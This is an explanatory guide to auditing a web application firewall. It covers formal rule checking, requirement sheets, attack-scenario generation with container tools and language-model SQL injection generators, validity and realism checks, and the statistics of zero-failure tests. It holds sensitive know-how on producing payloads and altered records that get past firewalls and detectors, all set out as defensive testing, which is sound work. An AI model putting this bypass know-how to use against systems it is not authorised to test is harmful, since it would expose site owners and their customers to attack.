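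Suppose the shop requires that its guest network never reach the database server. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, looks for a packet from the guest network to the database server that gets past every rule. Any such packet is a concrete gap for the auditor, and the rules meet the requirement if the solver proves that none exists. *Formal Checking of Multiple Firewalls* (2012) applies this method to several firewalls at once, with requirements such as allowing one zone to access another except for its remote-login server.

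The method works on real rule sets. *Provably Secure Networks* (2017) presents a tool that reads the exported rules of a Linux firewall, divides the whole address space into groups and summarises which groups can reach which others for a given service. Its developers proved the analysis correct with a theorem prover. When the tool can't interpret a condition, it substitutes an approximation designed to keep the conclusions valid. One limit is that firewalls also track which connections are already open, which existing analysis tools largely ignored, according to *Semantics-Preserving Simplification of Real-World Firewall Rule Sets* (2016).

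The same approach works for cloud access policies. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes Zelkova, a tool that translates the access policies of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, into logic for a solver. AWS says Zelkova covers all possible requests, whereas a simulator tests individual ones. AWS is describing its own product, but the distinction holds for any policy made of explicit rules.

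When software writes the rules, this kind of check can run before each new version goes live. *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (2025) describes a prototype that turns plain-language instructions into firewall rules. Two of its checks only give warnings, but a third can stop an unsafe rule. The prototype then runs a simulation before anyone reviews the result. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) adds that a network should meet its requirements at every stage of a rollout, because a change can open a gap halfway through and close it by the end.

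*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) reports a single proof that covers every policy in a limited class, including the complete access-control list of one release of the OPNsense firewall. A policy could presumably change without a new proof if it stays in that class. But the proof covers only whether the software enforces the policy as written, so someone still has to check that the policy is the right one.

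### Why a learned model has to be sampled

A learned classifier has no list of rules to compare with a requirement, but researchers can still prove that it meets some requirements. In *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models*, Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks to recognise attacks from packet sizes, timings and similar features, then proved that the networks met certain written requirements. One was that the model classify a defined kind of ordinary web traffic as benign. The proof took 41 seconds for a network with about 44,000 parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). For a network 65 times larger, with 2.8 million parameters, it took 480 times as long, at 19,708 seconds, or about five and a half hours. A WAF that retrains every night would need a new proof for each requirement after each retraining.

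Better tools may reduce the time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that included malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters and an image classifier with 138 million. The organisers still call neural network verification an open problem. *NNV3* (2026), a verification tool, adds a mode that gives probabilistic answers for networks where exact answers are infeasible.

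Faster proofs would not solve the harder problem of stating what to prove. Flood and colleagues write that "there can be no complete specification of malicious traffic". Covering every combination of directions for ten packets would have required 1,024 checks, so they kept four common combinations that accounted for about 60% of their malicious training data. The attack rules they could verify covered between 41% and 83% of the attack traffic in their datasets. Formal rules can also contain errors. The printed rule for one flooding attack labels the traffic benign, apparently because of a misprint, and a verifier using that rule would check the opposite of what was meant.

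For most learned classifiers, the auditor can only estimate the error rate by sending a sample of requests and counting the mistakes. The auditor may still be able to check parts of the surrounding software completely, such as an explicit rule that exempts a trusted address from inspection.

### Requests with no obvious answer

A customer who searches for "drop table" may want a table with folding leaves, but the same words also form a database command. Text like this belongs among the legitimate scenarios, and the WAF should let it through.

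Failed attacks are harder to classify. Besides the 117 exploitable attacks and 75 benign requests, Sun and colleagues tested 57 requests that had the form of an attack but could not be exploited. ModSecurity blocked 45 of them. Whether that was right or wrong makes a large difference to its results:

| Treatment of the 57 attack-like cases | Miss rate | False block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of both rates, as in the study | 3.4% | 20% |
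| Counted as attacks | 9.2% | 20% |
| Counted as legitimate traffic | 3.4% | 45% |

It is sensible to leave a harmless request out of the requirements when only an attacker would send it, because neither blocking nor admitting it would hurt the shop. The requirement sheet therefore needs a third answer, "either", alongside "block" and "admit". The auditor should use "either" only after checking the request against the shop's own software, because an attack that fails on a practice site may work on the shop's.

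Sometimes the text of a request doesn't show whether the firewall should block it. When a logged-in customer asks to see order 1002, the request is legitimate if the order is hers, but the same text is data theft if the order belongs to someone else. *Metamorphic Security Testing for Web Systems* generalizes this case by requiring tests to check whether each type of user can reach things reserved for another type. Yamamoto and Katsurai had a related problem with login bypasses, whose requests often looked normal. In a flooding attack, each request may be ordinary and only the pace reveals the attack, so the models of Flood and colleagues measure the time since the last connection between the same two addresses.

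For these attacks, a scenario has to specify who sends the request, what came before it and how quickly the requests arrive. If the WAF never receives that information, it cannot decide correctly under any policy, so the attack should not count as the WAF's miss. The sheet should then assign blocking the attack to another control, such as the shop's own check on who owns an order, and name the person responsible for that control.

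### When the system receives the answers

A test can also go wrong because the system under test has been given the correct answers. This is easy to overlook in Agbedo and Qu (2026), *State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement*, which tested how a security system carries out AI-recommended policy changes. The study ran each of 36 scenarios twice, with the same starting conditions and recommendation. One run used a scripted stand-in for a human operator. The other used a procedure that checked authorisation and evidence before a change and confirmed the result afterwards. The study gave each run a "Control" score from 0 to 1, the average of four measures covering records, accountability and the ability to undo a change. The scripted operator averaged 0.720 and the checking procedure 0.972.

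Agbedo and Qu simulated the AI recommendations without using an AI model. They derived fixed confidence values from the labels in their datasets, giving attack records 0.85 to 0.95 and benign records 0.15 to 0.45. The threshold was 0.7, so the simulated AI always classified records according to their labels. They state that they did not test the accuracy of AI recommendations, and their scores do not measure how many attacks such a system would miss.

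The two procedures were also scored by partly different rules, so the scoring may explain part of the 0.252 gap. Two individual failures are more useful to an auditor. In one scenario, the governed procedure correctly refused an unauthenticated change but kept no record of the refusal. In another, undoing a change took about two minutes against a one-minute limit. An organization that wants its WAF to record refused changes and undo changes quickly has to require both separately from correct blocking decisions.

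### The shop's requirement sheet

The shop's sheet lists the ten attack families in a form an auditor can test, giving the harm that defines each one, its severity, and the highest miss rate the shop will tolerate. The severity levels follow the five-point scale of Sun and colleagues, which runs from harmless probing at 1, through the compromise of a single account at 3, to running arbitrary commands or disclosing data in bulk at 5. A person should assign these levels, because the language models in that study matched the experts' severity rating for only 35% to 55% of payloads and, when they differed, usually rated the severity too high.

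| Family | The WAF must block a request that... | Severity | Tolerated miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database commands | changes the structure of a database query | 5 | 1% |
| System commands | makes the server run a command of the sender's choice | 5 | 1% |
| Harmful uploads | stores a file that the server will run | 5 | 1% |
| Private files | fetches a file from outside the public folders | 4 | 2% |
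| Internal connections | makes the server contact a machine inside the shop's network | 4 | 2% |
| Disguised requests | means one thing to the WAF and another to the web server | 4 | 2% |
| Stored scripts | saves a script that runs in other customers' browsers | 3 | 5% |
| Scripts in links | runs a script in the browser of whoever opens the link | 3 | 5% |
| Altered forms | submits a value that the form does not offer | 3 | 5% |
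| Software details | makes the server reveal its version or internal errors | 2 | 10% |

The limits are invented, and another shop could reasonably choose others. This shop tolerates false blocks in 1% of legitimate scenarios, or four of the 400, and none at checkout. The sheet also records the source of the correct answer for each family, which scenarios count as "either", and which attacks belong to another control. The shop finalizes and dates the sheet before the test so that nobody can adjust a limit to fit the result.

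Separate limits for each family matter because an average can hide a complete failure in one of them. On the night the WAF stopped blocking any attacks in one of the ten families, it would still have met a single overall limit of 10%.

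## Generating attack scenarios and checking that they are real

The shop's requirement sheet lists what the WAF must block, and the auditor needs 400 attacks to test it with. Old recordings, real attack tools and several kinds of attack-generating software can supply them, but much of the output is unusable. In one large study of generated database attacks, four of the seven generators produced payloads that mostly failed to run on their target database. A WAF that admits a broken attack has let nothing harmful through, so the auditor has to check that each attack works before counting it.

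Generators also differ in their output. Some send live packets over a network, and some write requests that the auditor's own software then sends. Others produce feature rows, each a line in a table that summarises a connection by its duration, packet count, byte count and similar measures. Many detection models take these rows as input, but a firewall receives packets. An auditor can therefore use rows only if the vendor gives access to the model itself, and the test then skips the part of the product that turns traffic into rows.

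The table lists the main kinds of generator, roughly in order of effort.

| Generator | Output | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed captures | Recorded packets, or requests taken from them | Checking the labels |
| Real attack tools in containers | Live packets | Setting up a vulnerable target for each attack |
| Variations of known attacks | Requests | Finding and discarding variants that no longer work |
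| Language models | Requests or feature rows, occasionally packet files | Model fees, and discarding broken output |
| Statistical models of traffic | Mostly packet headers or feature rows | Training data and computing time |
| Adversaries trained against a detector | Mostly feature rows | Building a stand-in detector to train against |

### Replayed captures and their labels

A capture is a recording of the packets that crossed a network. Free tools such as Tcpreplay can resend them, and an IDS that only listens will process them much like live traffic. A WAF is harder to test this way because it takes part in the connection. The recorded connection and login session have ended, so the auditor has to extract the requests and send them over a new connection with a fresh login.

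Replaying recorded traffic is a good way to check whether a firewall still blocks what it blocked last year. It can't test the firewall against anything newer than the recording, and it depends on labels marking which parts of the recording were attacks.

Those labels can be wrong even in CICIDS2017, a popular dataset of labelled traffic that researchers use to train and compare intrusion detectors. Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2025) recount its history in *ConCap*. The paper introducing the dataset appeared in 2018. In 2021, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen reported serious faults in the dataset, particularly in the labels on attack traffic. In 2022, Liu, Engelen and others published corrections to both CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor. The original paper had 1,600 citations in the third quarter of 2022 and 4,200 by the end of 2024. A detector's score on CICIDS2017 is therefore hard to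 interpret unless the researchers say which version they used.

The corrected version may still contain some errors because people relabelled the data by hand. According to Verkerken and colleagues, a 2024 study found design problems in most of the datasets used in earlier research.

Suppose 20 of the shop's 400 attack scenarios are actually ordinary requests mislabelled as attacks. A perfect WAF would admit all 20 and appear to have a miss rate of 5%. If someone then changed the WAF to correct these apparent misses, it would start blocking legitimate customers.

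### Real tools in isolated containers

Labelling is much easier when the auditor creates the attack traffic separately from other traffic. Verkerken and colleagues built ConCap, an open-source tool that runs real attack software against a real target and records the result. Each machine in the experiment is a container, a lightweight package that runs a program in isolation from the rest of the computer.

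A scenario file of typically less than a kilobyte describes the whole experiment, in four parts:

- The attacker part names the software to run, the command that starts the attack, how long it may last, and how much processor time and memory it gets.
- The target part names the software under attack and sets its resources in the same way.
- The network part sets the bandwidth and delay between them, and the share of packets that the network loses, corrupts or duplicates.
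- The label part gives the category that ConCap will attach to the recorded traffic.

The paper's example is a port scan, in which the attacker checks which services a machine offers. It runs for up to 30 seconds against an ordinary web server over a 100-megabit connection. ConCap reads the file, starts the containers, applies the network settings and waits until the target is ready. It then launches the attack and records the packets that reach the target. Afterwards it converts the packets into flow records, each a row of features for one connection, and labels every row.

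ConCap labels everything it records as attack traffic, because the attacker container runs only the specified attack and there is no background traffic. The researchers checked all the labels by hand and found no errors. However, the label records only which command produced the traffic. If the target runs a version of the software without the weakness, the attack fails but its traffic still gets the attack label, so the auditor needs a separate check that the attack did harm.

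#### Comparison with a real network

Traffic between containers might differ from traffic between physical machines in ways that affect a detector. The researchers therefore ran ten activities both in ConCap and on two physical computers connected by a switch. Four were attacks, such as password guessing, and the rest were common network commands and scans. The two setups produced the same number of flow records for all ten activities, but the same number of packets for only three.

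They then ran 21 variants of port scanning and password guessing to find out why. The number of flow records matched again, and the packets had the same content apart from expected differences in addresses and similar header fields. However, the two networks divided the data into packets differently. In one scan, the server returned a web page of about 11,000 bytes, which took two packets in ConCap and eight on the physical network. For password guessing, the machines also acknowledged received data at different rates, and ConCap produced 8% to 18% fewer packets.

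To measure how much results vary from run to run, the researchers repeated four activities 100 times in ConCap and ten times on the physical machines. A simple connection test and a basic port scan gave the same packet count every time. The other two varied:

| Activity | Packets, physical machines | Packets, ConCap | Flow records, physical machines | Flow records, ConCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full port scan | 2,751 ± 88 | 2,504 ± 6 | 1,091 ± 43 | 1,098 ± 1 |
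| Password guessing | 30,935 ± 37 | 26,960 ± 354 | 680 ± 0 | 680 ± 0 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, which show how far single runs typically fall from the average. ConCap's results varied less than the physical network's in the port scan and more in the password guessing. This variation should not matter much for a WAF that inspects the text of requests. A detector that uses packet counts or sizes could classify two runs of the same scenario differently, so an auditor testing one should run each scenario several times.

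The researchers also tested whether the differences affect detection. They trained five kinds of model on password-guessing traffic from CICIDS2017 and its successor, and the models detected 86% to 100% of ConCap's version of the same attack. In a second experiment, on a home network with about 50 devices, models trained on the real attack detected 89% to 100% of ConCap's version. When the researchers swapped the training and test traffic, the models detected at least 98% of the attack in both experiments.

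Verkerken and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of traffic are functionally equivalent for machine learning. That is reasonable for research on whether a model can learn an attack, but an audit needs more precision. Some of these models caught every example of the attack from their own dataset but missed 14% of ConCap's version. The shop's sheet allows a miss rate of at most 10% for any family, so a difference between laboratories could make a sound detector fail. An auditor who finds a miss rate of this size in a detector based on flow records should repeat the attack on the real network, with permission, before reporting a gap.

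#### When to use containers

ConCap starts an attack in under three seconds on a laptop and uses less than 40 megabytes of memory. Most of the work is finding or building a vulnerable target. The method suits attacks for which a tool or published exploit exists, and it is especially useful when the attack can't be recognised from a single request. In one demonstration, the attacker guessed a password on one machine, then used that machine to reach two internal servers. ConCap recorded and labelled the traffic at each of the three targets separately.

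ConCap, as described, has no firewall between the attacker and the target. Verkerken and colleagues suggest replaying the recorded traffic to a detector or giving the detector the flow records. To test a WAF, the auditor would have to put a test copy of the WAF between the attacker and the target.

### Variations of known attacks, by rule or by language model

An auditor can test whether a firewall recognises altered attacks by using software that changes the form of attacks known to work while trying to preserve their effect. Older programs do this with fixed rules. Language models can do it from examples or write new attacks from a description. Both produce requests that a WAF can receive, so they are the natural choice for the attack families on the shop's sheet that depend on what a request contains.

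In *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures* (May 2026), Karakoc and Yilmaz compared seven generators of SQL injection attacks, which the shop's sheet lists as "database commands". They also sent the payloads to a deliberately vulnerable application with a real MySQL database to see which ones ran.

Three of the generators were baselines:

- A rule-based program samples at random from the payload collection of sqlmap, a widely used tool for finding and exploiting SQL injection.
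- GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, writes payloads without examples or special instructions.
- GenSQLi gives GPT-4o templates and examples to vary. Karakoc and Yilmaz rebuilt it from its published description because the code was unavailable.

The other four were their own designs. RefleXQLi pairs a model that writes payloads with a second model that reviews them. RADAGAS retrieves examples from a curated collection of published attacks and gives them to a language model, then discards output that causes a database error or resembles earlier output too closely. Its three versions use GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All these models are well over a year old, and newer ones might make fewer mistakes.

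The ten WAFs came from six products. ModSecurity and Coraza were each tested at three levels of strictness, both with the OWASP Core Rule Set. The other four were WAF-Brain and CNN-WAF, two experimental WAFs based on neural networks, and the commercial WAFs of Cloudflare and AWS. The table gives the share of payloads that ran on the database and the share that four of the WAFs admitted.

| Generator | Ran on the database | Admitted by CNN-WAF | Admitted by ModSecurity, lowest level | Admitted by Cloudflare | Admitted by AWS |
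|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 21% | 51% | 0.5% | 7.3% | 0.9% |
| Rule-based | 23% | 51% | 12.9% | 13.7% | 15.0% |
| GenSQLi | 37% | 57% | 16.3% | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| RefleXQLi | 28% | 70% | 5.7% | 10.4% | 33.0% |
| RADAGAS, GPT-4o | 64% | 62% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| RADAGAS, DeepSeek-R1 | 61% | 78% | 0.3% | 10.2% | 0.4% |
| RADAGAS, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61% | 80% | 0.1% | 14.7% | 5.0% |

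Which WAF looks weak depends largely on the generator. RADAGAS with GPT-4o got half of its attacks past Cloudflare's WAF and none past AWS's, while RefleXQLi got 10% past Cloudflare's and 33% past AWS's. ModSecurity at its lowest level stopped almost everything from RADAGAS but admitted 16% of GenSQLi's payloads. Using two or three unrelated generators is therefore likely to reveal more than taking additional payloads from one.

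The study's ranking of the generators is less reliable. It puts RADAGAS with GPT-4o first, with an average "bypass rate" of 22.7%, but that average counts the database test as if it were an eleventh WAF, so a generator gets credit for payloads that run as well as for payloads that a WAF admits. Averaging the ten WAFs alone puts RefleXQLi first at 20.6%, followed by GenSQLi at 18.7%, with the three versions of RADAGAS between 17.8% and 18.6%. RADAGAS also had an advantage because the researchers tried 12 or 24 combinations of settings for each version and reported the best, while every other generator had one.

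The study's 240,000 payloads all came from RADAGAS, and the other four generators produced 5,000 each.

When the researchers gave RefleXQLi 11 working attacks from the GenSQLi paper as starting points, adapted to their test application, the share of its payloads that ran rose from 28% to 98%. The payloads also became more alike, and their structural diversity score fell from 0.99 to 0.69. An auditor may want to use both approaches, since varying working attacks wastes little effort and generating payloads more freely may produce forms that nobody has tried.

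An audit of a commercial WAF should also take the same precautions as this study. Karakoc and Yilmaz used their own test accounts with dummy pages behind them, ran the payloads only on their own server, and kept the payload-generating code private.

### Generators that produce feature rows

Some generators learn the statistical patterns of traffic from examples. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks together, one to generate samples and the other to distinguish them from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to real samples, and can then turn pure noise into a new sample.

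In *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Network Traffic Generation*, Sivaroopan, Silva and colleagues (2025) scored the methods in 86 papers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as realism and the computing power required. Simple statistical models needed little computing power and were easy to understand, but they reproduced complex patterns poorly. GANs reproduced patterns better but were less stable to train and can get stuck producing only a few kinds of sample. Diffusion models and transformers, the type of network behind language models, came closest to real traffic but generally needed more data and computing power. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, but are a reasonable first guide to how much computing power each method needs.

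According to the survey, most work on these methods covers packet headers and timing, and little of it covers packet content. This is the bigger problem for a WAF, which makes its decisions mostly on content. Content is hard to model, and encryption hides it from most points in a network.

Language models can also produce rows. In *Knowledge-to-Data*, Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) gave four models the Wi-Fi standard, descriptions of attacks and a set of statistical rules. Each model wrote a million labelled rows with 16 features, imitating AWID3, a dataset of real Wi-Fi traffic. The models did not produce packets, but a few other systems write packet files. In one described in the survey, a script outlines the traffic and a version of GPT-3 writes the packets.

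The most elaborate generators search for records that a particular detector will misclassify. *NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) used a diffusion model to alter attack records while keeping them plausible, and reports a success rate up to 30% higher than older methods. *The Role of Learning in Attacking Intrusion Detection Systems* (Domico, Noirot Ferrand and McDaniel, 2026) trained a program against a stand-in detector and got up to 48.9% of altered attack records past the real detectors on average.

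Results like these show that a detection model has weak spots, but not that anyone can send traffic with the altered features and still carry out the attack. Row generators are worth the effort when the vendor provides the model for direct testing, or when simpler methods have stopped finding gaps in it. Auditors should list each finding as a suspected gap until they have reproduced it with real packets. Developers can also train such an adversary and a detector together, but that is a way to repair the detector.

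### Checking that an attack works

An attack scenario is valid if it would do harm. The direct way to check this is to send it to a test copy of the application with no WAF in front and look for the harm named on the requirement sheet. The auditor should do this before the test, because the result determines which scenarios count.

Invalid scenarios can distort the miss rate in either direction. Suppose a generator writes 100 attacks, of which 30 work. The WAF admits 12, and six of those work. The raw miss rate is 12%, but the true rate is 20%, because the WAF missed six of the 30 working attacks. If none of the 12 worked, the raw rate would still be 12%, but the true rate would be zero.

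Karakoc and Yilmaz's rates appear to have this problem. GenSQLi's 16.3% rate against ModSecurity is 813 out of all 5,000 payloads, although only 37% of the 5,000 ran. The researchers sorted the 813 by hand and classed 11.2% as malformed and another 29.3% as posing no real threat, so around 330 of the apparent misses were not attacks by their standard.

That standard is debatable. The 29.3% were tautologies, which add an always-true condition to a database query. On a badly written login page, such a condition can let someone in without a password, though Karakoc and Yilmaz saw no real threat in these payloads. The shop's sheet requires the WAF to block any request that "changes the structure of a database query", so they would count as attacks if they worked on the shop's own pages.

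This also affects how to read the baselines' low scores. The sqlmap collection contains payloads for several kinds of database, and the real tool first identifies which kind the target uses. The study's version skipped that step and sampled payloads at random, so many were probably meant for a database other than MySQL. RADAGAS, in turn, scored high partly because it ran its output on a database and discarded whatever caused an error, a filter that could be added to any generator.

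To get 40 working attacks for one family, the shop's auditor should expect to generate about 63 candidates if 64% of them work, and about 187 if 21% do. Duplicates would raise both numbers. A valid attack must also reach the WAF, which the auditor can confirm only while running the test.

### Protocol compliance

Protocols set rules for packet size, header format, and the order and timing of messages. Sivaroopan and colleagues report that over 80% of the work on generating traffic does not consider these rules. Their figure covers all kinds of traffic, not only attacks. Some of the diffusion systems they describe correct the output afterwards to follow the rules.

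The usual check is to pass the traffic through standard software, such as a packet analyser or an ordinary web server, and see whether the software accepts it. For feature rows, the auditor can check whether the values are possible together. For example, a connection can't last zero seconds and contain packets a minute apart.

Non-compliant traffic tends to make a firewall look better than it is. If a generated request has a malformed header, the WAF may reject it for that reason, and the test records a blocked attack even though no rule against the attack was triggered. The auditor can check for this by sending the same request with the harmful part replaced by ordinary content. If the WAF blocks that too, the original block is not evidence that it detects the attack.

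A strict compliance filter can also remove scenarios that the audit needs. For example, the "disguised requests" on the shop's sheet often work by deviating from the standard. For that family, the auditor should check whether the shop's own web server accepts the request and acts on it, even if the request doesn't comply.

### Realism

Realism is how closely generated traffic resembles real traffic. According to Kumar and colleagues, several earlier reviews found no standard way to measure it. Researchers mostly compare the statistics of the real and generated data, or train a detector on one and test it on the other.

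Kampourakis and colleagues did both, and which model did better depended on the measure. Cosine similarity compares the overall direction of two sets of numbers, and 1 is a perfect match. All four language models averaged about 0.98, with ChatGPT-5 slightly ahead and Claude Opus 4.1 last. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic examines one feature at a time and gives the largest difference between the shares of real and generated rows that fall below any given value. ChatGPT-5's rows scored 0.29 on Wi-Fi frame duration, which means that at some duration the two shares differed by 29 percentage points. Claude's rows scored 0.12, a closer match.

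So the model ranked first overall was much worse than the one ranked last on an important detail. Neither measure predicted which model's rows would be most useful for training. The detector trained on Qwen3-Max's rows did best on real traffic, with an F1 score of 0.956, and the one trained on Claude's rows came second. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alerts that are correct, and its maximum is 1.

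Accuracy is the easiest of these measures to misread. About 97% of AWID3 is normal traffic, so a detector that never raises an alert is about 97% accurate. A neural network trained on Claude's rows was 96.9% accurate on real traffic, but its F1 score was only 0.67.

An auditor can demand too much realism from attack scenarios. Comparing them with recorded attacks favours scenarios that resemble past attacks, and a new attack may look quite different. The realism that matters is in details unrelated to the harm, such as the source address. If all the attacks come from one address, or carry the name of the same testing tool, the WAF may block them for that reason alone. The auditor can check for this by sending ordinary requests from the same address with the same tool and seeing whether they are blocked too.

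Realism matters more for the 400 legitimate scenarios, because tidy examples hide false blocks. WAPP's checks seemed to block few legitimate requests when the test data contained no heavily punctuated text. Where privacy rules allow, the shop's auditor should take these scenarios from real customers' requests, remove personal details, and include odd names and long comments.

### Variety

Copies of the same attack all test the same thing, so a set of scenarios needs variety. The simplest measure of variety is the share of scenarios that are unique. More detailed measures compare scenarios by wording, meaning, structure or effect. Karakoc and Yilmaz calculated six of these for every generator.

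The six measures of variety did not all rank the same generator first. The rule-based program scored highest on four of them, although only 30% of its payloads were unique and 23% ran. RefleXQLi's payloads were all unique, but 72% failed on the database. Invalid scenarios can be very varied, so the auditor should remove them before measuring variety.

The researchers found no significant correlation between the uniqueness of a generator's payloads and its average pass rate against the WAFs (−0.09), although they had expected generators with more varied payloads to get more of them through. With only seven generators, they could have missed a moderate correlation. RADAGAS with GPT-4o had the highest average pass rate and the lowest uniqueness (23%).

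A high pass rate is a weak argument against variety in an audit, because a generator can achieve one by sending many similar payloads through a single gap, and the auditor then learns of only that gap. Cloudflare's 49.5% could come from many weaknesses or from a few that RADAGAS hit repeatedly. To estimate how many there are, the auditor can group the admitted scenarios by cause, such as the rule that should have matched or the page and field involved, and count the groups.

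Recorded traffic can have the same problem, even in a large dataset. Verkerken and colleagues produced 6,720 flow records to test detectors on recent attacks, but all the records came from three exploits run under more than 320 combinations of network conditions. The dataset therefore covers a wide range of network conditions but few attacks. This also affects how much an auditor can conclude statistically from a given number of scenarios.

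### Independence from the training data

If the firewall has already learned from a scenario, blocking it doesn't show that the firewall can block new attacks. The auditor should check the training records for exact and near copies of each scenario. If the vendor refuses access to those records, the auditor can still ask what date the training data ends and which public datasets it includes.

A claim that generated data is independent can rest on weak evidence. Kampourakis and colleagues wanted to show that language models could imitate AWID3 without having seen it. As confirmation, they quote ChatGPT's statement that it had no access to the dataset. But AWID3 is public, so it may have been in the training data, and a language model can't reliably report whether it was. The researchers also derived their statistical rules from 100,000 rows of AWID3, so the generated rows depended on it even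 if it was not in the training data. A firewall trained on AWID3 would therefore have an advantage when tested on those rows.

The generator and the firewall's rules can also draw on the same source without anyone noticing. RADAGAS uses public guides and collections well known to security researchers. ModSecurity and Coraza admitted at most 0.3% of its payloads at any strictness level, which Karakoc and Yilmaz attribute to established rules covering known payloads very well. The low figure is reassuring for published attacks, but the same two WAFs admitted around 15% of GenSQLi's payloads at their lowest strictness level.

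The best protection is a set of held-out scenarios that neither the firewall nor its developers have seen. The auditor can write some of them after the policy version under test is fixed, or build them from weaknesses that became public after the firewall's training data ended. A self-adapting firewall may learn from the test, so a held-out scenario can lose its value once the auditor has sent it.

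Verkerken and colleagues trained ten detectors on the corrected versions of CICIDS2017 and its successor, and confirmed that these performed as well as in earlier studies, which typically reported near-perfect results. They then used ConCap to run three exploits published in 2024 against vulnerable printing, mapping and system software. The detectors caught less than 60% of the resulting traffic in every case, and less than 25% in most.

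## What a set of scenarios can and cannot detect

Suppose the shop's auditor sends the WAF 400 working attacks, and the WAF blocks them all. It may have no gaps, or it may have gaps that none of the 400 attacks hit. To judge which is more likely, the auditor needs to know how the generator chose the attacks and whether they amounted to 400 separate tests.

### Reach and the chance of finding a gap

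A gap is a kind of attack traffic that the policy wrongly lets through. Reach is the probability that one scenario from a generator falls into a given gap. If one in a hundred scenarios from a generator falls into the gap, the reach is 1%.

A single scenario misses the gap with probability 1 − *r*, where *r* is the reach. If the scenarios are independent, meaning that the result of one tells the auditor nothing about the result of another, then *n* valid scenarios all miss the gap with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore

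1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

| Reach | Chance that 400 scenarios find the gap | Scenarios needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 98% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 33% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 4% | About 30,000 |
| 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

The shop's test would almost certainly reveal the loss of a whole attack family, since each family makes up 10% of the scenarios. About 24 of 25 such tests would miss a gap with a reach of 0.01%.

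If a WAF has several gaps, the number a test should find on average is the sum of the chances of finding each one. With two gaps at a reach of 1%, two at 0.1% and one at 0.01%, 400 scenarios find an average of about 2.7 of the five.

Reach depends on the generator as well as the gap. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about fuzzers, which are programs that automatically generate test inputs. A fuzzer cannot find bugs in code that its inputs never reach, and there is no general way to work out exactly which code that is. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares a fuzzer to a net that cannot catch anything smaller than its mesh. If the shop's generator never logs in, it has zero reach for a gap on the order-history page, however many scenarios it produces.

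Using two unrelated generators guards against relying on one that can't expose a particular gap, with a modest loss in the chance of detection if the other generator can. Suppose each scenario from one generator has a 1% chance of exposing the gap, scenarios from the other have no chance, and the auditor doesn't know which generator is which. Taking all 400 scenarios from one generator gives either a 98% chance of finding the gap or no chance, depending on which one the auditor picks. Taking 200 from each gives an 87% chance.

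### What 400 blocked attacks show

In a zero-failure test, a system must pass every run. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes the simple version, which assumes that every run has the same probability of failure. If the WAF's true miss rate is *p*, it blocks all 400 attacks with probability (1 − *p*)^400. That probability is 5% when *p* is 0.75% and lower when *p* is higher, so 0.75% is the 95% upper limit on the miss rate. For any test with no failures, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of scenarios.

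The upper limit is not the most likely miss rate. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next attack gets through as 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* clean results, or about 0.25% after 400. Unlike the upper limit, this estimate assumes that every possible miss rate was equally plausible before the test, and there is little reason to believe that about a firewall.

Auditors should also check which formula their software uses to calculate the confidence interval for the failure rate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, gives a common formula for large samples, in which the interval's width depends on the square root of the observed failure rate. If no attacks get through, the interval runs from zero to zero, which would mean that the WAF was certain to block every attack.

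#### Limits for each family

A clean result for one family of 40 is much weaker evidence than a clean result for all 400, because the upper limit on the miss rate for 40 is 7.2%. The shop's requirement sheet allows a miss rate of 1% for database commands. A WAF that missed exactly 1% of them would block all 40 about two times in three, and a somewhat worse WAF would often block them all too. The test can therefore show that a WAF fails the requirement, but not that it meets it.

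| Tolerated miss rate | Number of families | Scenarios per family if none gets through | Scenarios per family if one gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 299 | 473 |
| 2% | 3 | 149 | 236 |
| 5% | 3 | 59 | 93 |
| 10% | 1 | 29 | 46 |

To support every limit on the sheet at 95% confidence, the shop would need at least 1,550 valid attacks, with no misses in any of the ten families. With 40 attacks per family, it can support only the 10% limit for requests that reveal software details. The shop can pay for a larger test, accept looser limits, or concentrate its scenarios on the three most severe families. Before the test, it should choose among these options and decide how many misses it will allow, because adding scenarios until the results look acceptable makes the stated confidence too high.

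The same caution applies to false blocks. The sheet allows four in 400 legitimate requests, which is 1%. But if the WAF blocks exactly four, the upper limit on its false block rate is about 2.3%.

Another reason to look at the two rates together is that developers may have already adjusted a system to pass a zero-failure test, a possibility that *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* considers. A WAF vendor could do this by lowering the blocking threshold until the WAF blocked every attack in a practice set, but it would then also block more legitimate requests.

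#### The generator's attacks and the attackers'

All these limits apply to attacks drawn from the same distribution as the generator's. Suppose the WAF admits four of the 40 database attacks and blocks all the others. It misses 10% of database attacks, but its overall miss rate is 1% because database attacks make up a tenth of the attacks in the test. If they made up half of the attacks the shop receives, the expected miss rate would be 5%.

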